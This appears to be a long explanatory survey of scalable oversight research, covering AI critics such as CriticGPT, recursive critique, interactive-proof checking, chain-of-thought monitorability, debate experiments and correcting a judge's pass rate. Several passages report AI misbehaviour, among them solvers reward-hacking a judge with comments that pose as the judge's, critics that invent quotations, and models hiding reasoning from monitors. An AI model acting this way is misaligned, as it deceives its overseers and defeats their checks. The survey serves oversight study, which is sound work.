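Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to imitate critiques that people had written of short summaries. One summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that it was a video game. Readers could confirm this from the story, which ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve". With the models' help, people found about 50% more faults. They also found 50% more of the faults that other people had planted in misleading summaries. The result for planted faults is better evidence because those faults were certainly real.

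The researchers also compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could name the flaw. As models grew, their ability to name flaws did not clearly catch up with their ability to detect them. A model's verdict may therefore depend on knowledge that its critique leaves out.

OpenAI extended the approach to code with CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4 (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors added subtle bugs to programs that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and ranked several critiques of the altered program. OpenAI used these rankings to train the critic with RLHF. On programs with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also caught far more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five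 years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

CriticGPT also reported many more trivial or non-existent bugs than people did. Models that invented more bugs tended to catch more real ones too, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include the right one. Contractors who edited the critic's draft wrote reviews about as thorough as the critic's own, with fewer invented bugs, but still more than people working alone included.

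An invented fault does more harm when people cannot check it. Suppose 10 of 100 programs contain a serious bug, and a critic finds 8 of them but also reports a bug in 18 of the 90 sound programs, so only 8 of its 26 complaints are right. A reviewer who can test each complaint wastes 18 tests, but one who cannot may reject 18 sound programs, or may lose trust in the critic and ignore the 8 real bugs.

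The planted bugs also made the critiques easier to judge, because contractors had a description of each bug. When they compared critiques of unaltered programs, they agreed with each other less, and critics trained on those comparisons performed worse. In real use nobody has a description of the bug, so the study probably overstates how well people can judge critiques on their own.

In a further test, CriticGPT reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. When other contractors re-rated answers from the flawless group without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. CriticGPT probably found real faults that people had missed. But its critiques may also have misled some reviewers, and the answers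 it flagged may have been worse than average to begin with.

McAleese and colleagues tested mostly short programs and did not study bugs spread across many parts of a program. They also assumed, without testing it, that better reviews would lead to better-trained models.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) shows how much a critic's usefulness depends on what it is given to read. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the AI system replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give enough information. A judge model given only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it quoted a price range from one of them, which a person can find in the passage in seconds.

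Requiring each complaint to cite a numbered sentence from the source as evidence reduced false complaints only slightly, from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

Acting on wrong complaints can also make answers worse. In one test, a model's answers met 84% of their requirements at first, but only 70% after the model revised them using complaints from a judge that could not see the task. When the model was simply told to revise, its answers met 87%, and when it was given a correct list of failures, they met 90%. A judge that cannot see the task is an extreme case, but complaints from one that saw the user's request without the specific requirements lowered the figure almost as much.

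### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is too hard to check, a second critic can review it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, propose that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that this also holds for critiques of critiques, and so on. Suppose one critic objects that step 14 of a long proof divides by a number that could be zero, and another replies that the number is always positive. A judge can then check whether that number can be zero instead of searching the whole proof for mistakes.

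Their procedure has four levels:

1. Two people or models each answer a question and show their reasoning.
2. Two critics each read both responses, explain which reasoning is sound, and give their own answer.
3. Two further critics read the responses and the critiques, and again give their own answers.
4. A final judge reads everything so far and answers the question.

The researchers tested this with 32 graduates on five tasks, with 64 multiple-choice questions each. They then had people judge work by Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, on harder mathematics questions that most participants could not solve.

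| What the person did | Accuracy, judging people's work | Accuracy, judging the model's work | Accuracy of the model's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the question alone | 66.3% | 43.8% | – |
| Judged two responses | 82.5% | 68.8% | 63.3% |
| Judged two critiques | 90.6% | 70.3% | 61.7% |
| Judged two critiques of critiques | 93.8% | 65.6% | 64.1% |

When people judged other people's work, accuracy rose from the first level to the second and from the second to the third on all five tasks. Such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance, but it does not show that critiques become easier to judge at each level, because later judges also see more candidate answers. If people are right 66.3% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one of two responses is right 89% of the time, so the next judge usually sees the correct answer.

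To control for effort, Wen and colleagues compared each level with majority votes using the same total effort. On mathematics, a vote among independent responses was right 81.8% of the time, a vote among critiques 86.6%, and a single critique of critiques 90.6%. Across the five tasks, the critique of critiques beat the vote among critiques by between 0 and 4 percentage points. Differences this small are weak evidence with 64 questions per task.

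The results for the model's work are even less clear. Of 64 questions, people answered 44 correctly when they judged responses, 45 when they judged critiques and 42 when they judged critiques of critiques. These differences are smaller than the standard error, which at an accuracy of 70% is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 64), or about 6 percentage points. The large improvement came when people could first read the model's responses, and rose from the 28 questions they had solved alone to 44. Copying one of those responses would have given the right answer about 63% of the time.

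Wen and colleagues ran the same test with a smaller model and with English questions. Accuracy did not rise at every level in any of the four combinations of model and subject. When people judged the larger model's work on the English questions, their accuracy fell from 67.2% at the first level of judging to 64.1% at the second, then rose to 71.9% at the third.

The researchers also removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. A model's responses and critiques are most likely to share a mistake on the questions it always gets wrong, which are also the questions where people most need help. If both critics miss the same fault, the next judge has no disagreement to investigate and may become more confident in the wrong answer.

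Models did not do well when they performed every level themselves. When Qwen2.5-14B judged one correct and one incorrect response, its critique reached the correct answer 55.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% when both responses were incorrect. Current models may be better critics than these older ones.

### Deliberation as an interactive proof

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) sets out conditions under which a series of questions guarantees that someone will catch a false claim. Adding more critiques does not by itself guarantee this. The paper adapts the interactive proof, an idea from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover whose honesty it cannot assume. Here, the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person who may make mistakes.

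The main example is a conference schedule that a model says has no conflicts. Before the discussion starts, the organiser lists everything that must be true, such as no speaker having two sessions at once. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails.

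Two numbers limit how often one round can let a false claim through. Let q be the highest probability that a check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly. Let c be the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. A false claim fails the check if the person makes no mistake and the check exposes the error, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). The claim therefore passes with probability at most

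1 − c(1 − q)

This allows for the worst case, in which the claim passes whenever the person makes a mistake. With q = 0.5 and c = 0.9, a false claim passes one round at most 55% of the time. Over several rounds, these limits multiply, even if the model adapts its answers to earlier questions.

True claims can also fail, because the person may misread the evidence or the model may not provide what the person asked for. If the model gives an adequate answer with probability at least a, a true claim survives n rounds with probability at least (a × c)ⁿ. The table uses q = 0.5 and a = 0.99.

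| Rounds | False claim accepted, at most (c = 0.9) | True claim accepted, at least (c = 0.9) | False claim accepted, at most (c = 0.99) | True claim accepted, at least (c = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 89.1% | 50.5% | 98.0% |
| 3 | 16.6% | 70.7% | 12.9% | 94.1% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 56.2% | 3.3% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 31.5% | 0.1% | 81.8% |

The reviewer's reliability has little effect on how many false claims are accepted, but a large effect on how many true ones are. If each check has a 10% risk of error, ten rounds almost rule out accepting a false claim, but the guaranteed chance of accepting a true one falls below a third. The actual chance may be higher, because a reviewer's mistake does not always make a check fail.

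Several small checks can be better than one complete check if they are much easier to do. In one example, a person checks the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. Zhang and colleagues assume that a person who redoes the whole multiplication gets it right only 93.8% of the time, so a wrong product could pass in up to 6.2% of cases. Five short random tests, with the same total effort, reduce this limit to 3.3% and accept a correct product at least 91.1% of the time. The result depends on the assumed difficulty, because if the full multiplication is half as demanding, it also meets the targets of at most 5% false acceptances and 10% false rejections.

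The method works badly when a single fault could be anywhere in a long list. If a schedule has 100 requirements and violates only one, a random check finds the fault 1% of the time. With c = 0.9, the organiser would need more than 300 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting a faulty schedule down to 5%. Anyone who knew where the fault was could prove it with one check, but a model defending the schedule has no incentive to point it out. This is one reason to have a second model argue the opposite side.

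The organiser can also ask about anything suspicious, but the model's answers may steer those questions away from the fault, so only the random checks have a known chance of finding it. The person must also remain reliable when a model gives accurate evidence in a confusing form, so an average success rate from ordinary use is not enough to establish c.

Nobody has yet tested the theory with people. Zhang and colleagues simulated one model questioning another, but did not use prescribed checks with a known chance of finding an error. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones without changes. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. A conversation can therefore look like careful questioning without helping a reviewer tell whether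 the answer is right.

Many important judgements have no complete list of requirements to sample from. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, sort ten criteria for judging scientific papers by whether reviewers can establish the truth when they decide. They think reviewers can check only one relatively reliably, which is whether the paper reports everything it should. Reviewers have some of the evidence for five others, including technical correctness, but no reliable answer to check against for the remaining four, including novelty and importance. Wang and colleagues recommend that whoever writes a critique not also turn it into a recommendation to accept or reject. Applied to a model judge, this would mean that the model supplies claims for people to test and a person decides how much each one matters.

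### When the stated reason is not the real one

A model may give a good reason for its ranking that played no part in how it chose that ranking. For example, it could prefer program A because the style resembles its own, then look for a fault in program B to justify the choice. A reviewer would learn something about program B from the explanation but would misunderstand how the model judges programs.

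Researchers had hoped to reduce this problem by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can reveal an intention to misbehave, but that it misses some cases and may stop working as developers change how they build models.

Evidence from late 2026 supports that warning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests new models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

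One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI found GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. A model with this ability could compare two long answers without writing anything down and then compose an explanation for the reader.

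AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled when the reasoning was tens of thousands of words long. The test shows that models can control what their reasoning reveals when asked to, but it doesn't measure how often they do so in normal use.

These changes seem to come with progress in general ability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect but expects written reasoning to become a less reliable guide as models improve.

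A reason that people can check for themselves partly avoids the problem. Program B pays for eight hours instead of nine on the timesheet the model chose, regardless of why the model chose it. The reviewer does not have to trust the model's account of its own thinking, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. Zhang and colleagues rely on the same principle. They treat a passed check as evidence about the claim, and their guarantee does not depend on the model's internal workings.

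However, a biased judge can mislead people using only true statements. Suppose A has six serious faults and B has two. A judge that favours A can report both faults in B and none in A. The reviewer can confirm that both reported faults are real and still rank the programs wrongly. The organiser in the conference example reduces this risk by writing the list of requirements before the model answers, so the model cannot choose what gets checked. Similarly, the reviewer could choose a set of test timesheets in advance and run both programs on all of them.

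A person who checks a model's reasons for its rankings learns little about how the model will rank outputs when nobody is checking. A model that prefers programs written in its own style may find a real fault in the competing program 50 times in a row, because most long programs contain one. To predict its next thousand rankings, developers would need to know what determines its choices or check a random sample of those rankings themselves.

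## Debate before a human judge

A model that justifies its own ranking can report every fault in the program it ranks lower and none in the one it ranks higher. Debate adds a second model that defends the opposite ranking. Each model is rewarded for exposing the other's errors, so the second has an incentive to report the faults that the first left out. The judge is a person or a weaker model. A judge who cannot compare two long programs may still be able to settle the narrower question that the debaters end up disagreeing about.

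In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models to debate before a human judge by rewarding whichever debater convinces the judge. They hoped that telling the truth would be the best way to win.

### Following a dispute to a single step

In the earlier example of two payroll programs, the first model ranks A above B because B underpays people who work through the night when the clocks go back. The second model objects that A underpays people who work on public holidays. The first replies that a later part of A adds the holiday supplement. The second answers that this part skips employees on weekly pay, which the first denies.

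The judge can now run A on one timesheet from a weekly-paid employee who worked eight hours on 1 January at a double rate of $40 an hour. If A pays $160 instead of $320, the second model is right about the fault. The judge can then use payroll records to compare the two faults. If 12 night workers each lose one hour's pay ($20) a year, B's fault costs staff $240 a year. If 50 weekly-paid employees each work two public holidays a year, A's fault costs them $16,000 a year. The judge then has good grounds for ranking B above A without having read any code. B might still have a worse fault, but the first model had a strong incentive to mention it.

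Debate saves the judge more work when the argument is longer. Suppose one model claims a total that depends on 1,024 additions, and its opponent says the total is wrong. The first model has to state the running total at the halfway point. If that figure is wrong, the opponent disputes the first half, and if it is right, the opponent disputes the second. Each round halves the disputed part, so after ten rounds the judge has one addition to check.

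### The premises of the argument

The case for debate has five premises:

1. The two models are about equally capable, so each can find the other's errors.
2. One model's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from letting a falsehood pass.
3. A lie is harder to defend than to refute.
4. The judge can tell who is right about the last, narrow claim.
5. Training finds strategies close to the best ones available.

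If all five hold, a model does best by arguing for the truth, and developers can use the judge's verdicts as a reward.

The sums show why the third premise is plausible. A wrong total needs at least one wrong addition. Its defender has to keep every intermediate figure consistent with the rest, while the opponent only has to expose one mistake. Irving and colleagues also drew on the theory of computation. A judge who can only do fast calculations can check a written proof for any problem in a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most researchers believe is much larger. But this result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which real debaters don't have.

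Models often share blind spots, and the first premise fails when the two debaters do, because neither will point out the error. Irving and colleagues treated the fourth premise, that people are good enough judges, as something to test by experiment.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Some false arguments, which researchers call obfuscated arguments, are easy to write but almost impossible to refute. They are long, and neither debater can find the flaw with reasonable effort.

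Suppose a model claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The model argues that there is no divisor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Its opponent can run a standard test that shows the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the divisors, and finding them would take far too long. The opponent therefore has to guess which half to dispute, and the disputed half is then split in the same way. After about 1,000 guesses a single candidate is left, and it is almost certainly not a divisor. The judge divides the number by it, finds a remainder and sides with the false claim.

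In this case the opponent could show the judge the test instead. In a dispute about a research plan, the opponent may have no such test to show. An expert can be confident that a long argument goes wrong somewhere without being able to say where.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed an answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which gives the two models different jobs:

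1. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of them and says whether the probability is too high or too low.
4. The prover splits that claim in turn, and the process repeats until the judge can check a claim directly.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw in an argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 independent steps, all of which must be right, and the estimator thinks each is 99.9% likely to be right. The whole argument then has about a 37% chance of being right (0.999^1000), so the estimator can doubt the conclusion while finding every step plausible. The prover can object that one step is certain, but correcting that step's probability to 100% raises the argument's overall chance by less than 0.1 percentage points.

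The main condition for this guarantee is stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the steps must not change the conclusion much. The 1,000-step chain is unstable, because raising each step from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the conclusion from 37% to 90%. A prover with a correct argument of this kind might still lose. Conclusions that rest on several independent lines of evidence are more stable, although ten studies that share a doubtful assumption are not really independent. The prover must also know how to answer the smaller claims correctly. Under these conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest opponent uses.

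Nobody knows how many of the arguments that matter in research or policy are stable. The experiments below do not settle this, because none was designed to provoke obfuscated arguments.

### Whether debate helps people

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues published *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an experiment with 507 online participants. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on 10 scientific and technical topics that few people know well. On supersonic air travel, for example, someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to accept the false statement that US policy in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, and to reject the true statement that it restricted an existing market. In each of five set-ups, about half of the participants started with the right general belief about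 their topic and half with the wrong one.

Each participant chose the statement they believed, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and chose again after reading a debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. In the single-adviser set-up, one copy defended either the true statement or the false one, and the participant could question it. Two other groups read a debate and then discussed it, one with other people and the other with two models.

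| Set-up | Correct before | Correct after debate or advice | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
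| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Only the rises in the plain debate and the two votes were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues calculated the votes by combining individual verdicts from the debate and discussion groups, rather than by running separate experiments.

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The percentages fit a group of about 92 people, 38 of them right before the debate and 53 after it. At that size the standard error is about 5 points, so the final accuracy is not clearly better than chance. The group also started well below 50%, so random changes of mind would have raised its accuracy toward 50%. The group with a single adviser started higher and had less room to improve. The two groups' final accuracies differ by 8.9 points, little more than one standard error of that difference.

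Accuracy rose after the debate in every group that read one. Judges who were more confident were also more often right. Among the people who judged the same question before and after a debate, 61.3% were right afterwards, rising to 74.0% among those who were at least 75% confident. This supports training reward models only on the choices that raters are confident about, although raising the threshold to 85% left just 27.6% of the judgements.

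Weighted voting was about 4 percentage points more accurate than individuals were. Discussion among people did not improve accuracy, so a developer with several raters would do better to collect their verdicts separately than to have them confer.

Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no outside experts verified them. The topics were difficult because they were unfamiliar, not because they required long chains of reasoning. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to two opposing advocates, but it does not test whether debate can reduce a complex dispute to a step that people can check.

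Model judges gave mixed results on the same debates. When the judges had no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0% after debate, a drop that could be chance, and from 84.4% to 76.6% after advice from a single adviser. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate could add little because the models already had most of the facts.

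Panels of models tended to follow the majority. The researchers gave some of the judges in each panel a false belief about the topic and the others a true one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge with the true belief who was in the minority abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time. A judge with the false belief who was in the minority adopted the right answer only 17.7% of the time. Mixing different models with different personas reversed this pattern, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%.

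### Why earlier experiments disagreed

Experiments on debate have produced conflicting results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of argument did not help people answer QuALITY questions about long stories. In 2023 and 2024, teams led by Julian Michael and Akbir Khan found that debate worked better than a single adviser on the same kind of question. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton's team at Google DeepMind found that debate often did no better than letting the judge answer directly.

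Much of the difference comes from whether the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. In the successful experiments, they had one, and a debater could win by quoting the line that settled the question. Debate's advantage shrank when the judge could also read the passage or when the task involved no hidden text. Hiding a passage simulates a rater who has not seen the evidence, but not the harder oversight problem of a rater who has a whole proof and cannot follow it.

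In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked for conditions under which debate helps a judge who can see everything. In their experiments, one model solved a problem and argued for its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and neither had to defend a view it did not hold. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. The last column below shows how much debate improved the judge's score compared with hearing only the solver. The score is macro-F1, shown on a 100-point scale, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

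| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
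| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The first two pairs have almost the same gap in problem-solving, but debate helped only one of them, so a stronger debater was not enough to make debate help. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critic's opinion to read. This explanation is promising, but it is based on only five pairs and needs more tests.

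Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, the kind of one-sided critique that people can already use without a debate. This is a problem for the original argument, which relies on several rounds to narrow the dispute. However, nobody had trained these models to debate, so they may have been poor at narrowing it.

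Debate has also had disappointing results so far on a task closer to its intended use, spotting deliberately corrupted AI safety research. Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026), in the research note *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, report little or no benefit over a lone model judge.

### Training models to debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Google DeepMind, August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained models on debate instead of only prompting them to debate. RLAIF is reinforcement learning with a model in place of the human rater. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to solve competition mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the answers. The judge's weights stayed fixed. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

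In the baseline, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether it was correct. The reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The baseline soon learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It claimed that problems were flawed, used authoritative language and wrote comments posing as the judge's. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. With a critic, the judge's verdicts continued to reflect whether solutions were correct. The solver did not learn to impersonate the judge, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally claimed that a problem was flawed.

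The best accuracy on new problems was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for a model trained on the answer key. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer-key model, though the improvement was only about two points. Debate's accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This is more useful than the small improvement, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

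The model learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it assessed one solution at a time. The judge was apparently choosing on features other than correctness, a weakness that also affects human comparisons.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The solver then needed an extra round, in which it answered the critic, to nearly match the accuracy it had reached with one critique under the stronger judge. Rebuttals may therefore help more in training, or with very weak judges, than they did in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

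### Errors that debaters learn to exploit

Debate kept the solver from exploiting the judge but gave the critic a reason to do so. In early runs, the judge favoured length, so critics wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to require critiques to be 50 to 150 words long. They think exploitation of the judge is probably the default without such limits, but acknowledge that a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle mistake.

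Critics still found other methods, including quibbling over ambiguous wording. Against the weakened judge, they also invented quotations and put false claims in bold type. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because it received more reward for attacking them. The researchers also used the answer key to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth. This critic learned only slowly, even though the same model could learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model may therefore be able to identify a wrong solution but unable to persuade the judge that it is wrong.

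Such errors do more harm in a debate than their frequency suggests, because debaters choose which steps to dispute. Suppose a judge is always wrong about one kind of step, which makes up 1% of all steps, and right about all others. The judge would be right on 99% of randomly chosen steps. But a debater who has learned about the weakness can steer the dispute to that kind of step whenever the argument contains one, and the judge will get it wrong every time.

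In a 2026 paper on what they call judge hacking, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues argue that systematic errors of this kind can let a dishonest debater win, and that juries of varied judges may reduce the risk. This works only if the judges do not share the same weakness. Carro and colleagues' results fit this reasoning, since larger panels of identical models did no better. However, their debaters defended assigned statements and were not trained to find a judge's weaknesses, so the experiment did not test human votes against debaters who had learned to exploit them.

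### Advisers who can change their minds

Models have less incentive to mislead when they don't have to compete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) presents a method in which two advisers look for the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. After each exchange, an adviser can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then gives the final answer.

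The researchers tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions. The two advisers had started with different answers to each question, one of them correct. The table shows how often the judges were right, averaged over two judges and three sets of questions.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 as advisers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
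| Independent advice from both | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Collaboration | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |

Debate did worse than giving the judge two separate pieces of advice. Collaboration beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, advisers and questions, though debate led by about 3 points when the judges were stronger.

However, the judge did very little in the collaborative method. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then almost always accepted their answer, so the results mostly measure how often two models persuade each other of the right answer. Always trusting the more accurate adviser in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than collaboration.

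Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are trying to find the truth, and warn that two advisers can settle on the same wrong answer. Collaboration is therefore a reasonable way to get better answers from models that developers trust, while debate aims to work with models they do not trust.

### Judging ever more capable debaters

Oversight gets harder as the overseen model becomes more capable than its overseer. Engels and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, using four games: debate, the deception game Mafia, a contest to hide or find malicious code, and a war game. They rated players on the Elo scale from chess, which is the Bradley-Terry model in different units. A lead of 400 points means a 91% chance of winning.

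They then studied chains of oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. For a total gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and 9% to 14% of the time in the other three games. All four rates fell further as the gap grew. Even debate would fail almost half the time, so it could not be the only safeguard for a dangerous system. Short steps still leave a substantial risk, because every step must succeed. If each of four steps succeeds 90% of the time independently, the whole chain succeeds only 66% of the time.

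In a 90-minute exchange in August 2026, Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of catastrophe from advanced AI, discussed how far such methods can go, among other subjects. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began with superalignment, the problem of aligning AI systems far more capable than people, which he expects to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving, now chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

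Their disagreement does not come from Irving thinking there is plenty of time. In an interview with Tom Reed for 80,000 Hours, which publishes interviews about global risks, Irving said that AI development should already have slowed down. Irving also does not describe scalable oversight as a complete plan, and said that the leading companies' strategies all seem to combine it with training a model's character and a lot of monitoring.

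The evidence on debate can support optimism or pessimism. The pessimistic case is that every guarantee depends on the judge being right about the final step, while training rewards debaters for finding steps the judge gets wrong. Kenton and colleagues noticed that their critics were winning by length because the researchers had an answer key and a judge they could study. With a much more capable model and no answer key, a debater might find a weakness that no researcher knows to look for. Institutions under commercial pressure would have to discover it before the first serious failure.

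The optimistic case for debate is that it uses the stronger model's own abilities to supervise it, so the critic improves along with the solver, and the person only has to judge the point on which the two disagree. Experiments revealed the failures found so far, and a word limit was enough to contain one of the worst. With prover-estimator debate, researchers have also made progress on a theoretical obstacle, at least for stable arguments. On this view, debate only has to keep models reliable enough to help build the next generation of safeguards, even if it would not work for every possible superintelligence.

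Researchers could test the two outlooks against each other by training debaters for a long time against human judges, on questions with withheld answers. They would measure how often the judges are right about the steps the debaters lead them to. If that accuracy kept falling as the debaters improved, whatever rules and juries the researchers tried, the pessimists would have the better case.

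## Measuring capability with a small number of human checks

To measure a model's capability, developers need to know what share of a set of tasks it gets right, but they don't need a correct verdict on every task. A cheap model judge can therefore be useful even if it makes many mistakes, as long as people check enough of its verdicts to learn how often it accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones.

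### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Suppose a model does a share a of its tasks correctly, and a judge passes correct work at rate t and incorrect work at rate f. The share of all work that the judge passes is

q = a × t + (1 − a) × f = f + a(t − f)

Solving for a gives the true accuracy:

a = (q − f) / (t − f)

If the judge passes 90% of correct work, 20% of incorrect work and 62% of all work, the true accuracy is (0.62 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.60. Out of 1,000 answers, 600 are correct and the judge passes 540 of them. It also passes 80 of the 400 incorrect ones, for a total of 620. The uncorrected 62% is close to the true accuracy only because the 60 correct answers the judge rejects nearly offset the 80 incorrect ones it passes. If a model were right 20% of the time, the same judge would pass 34% of its work.

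Epidemiologists use this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Dividing by t − f magnifies any error in q. In the example, an error of one percentage point in q moves the answer by 1.4 points. With t = 0.6 and f = 0.4, the same error would move the answer by 5 points. If t and f are equal, the judge's verdicts carry no information and the formula gives no answer.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates t and f from a small set of human-labelled outputs and uses them in a statistical test on a much larger unlabelled set. This kind of test can answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model fails less often than a set limit, while controlling the risk of a false positive.

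### Error rates measured on easier work

The correction works only if t and f are the same on the work people checked as on the work developers want to measure. People can often check only the easier work. On harder work by a stronger model, t is likely to fall and f to rise, as Zhou and colleagues' results suggest.

Suppose people measured t = 0.9 and f = 0.2 on easy tasks, and the judge then passes 62% of the answers to hard tasks. The developer would report an accuracy of 60%. The table shows the true accuracy for different values of the judge's error rates on the hard tasks.

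| t on hard tasks | f on hard tasks | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 44% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 55% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 40% |

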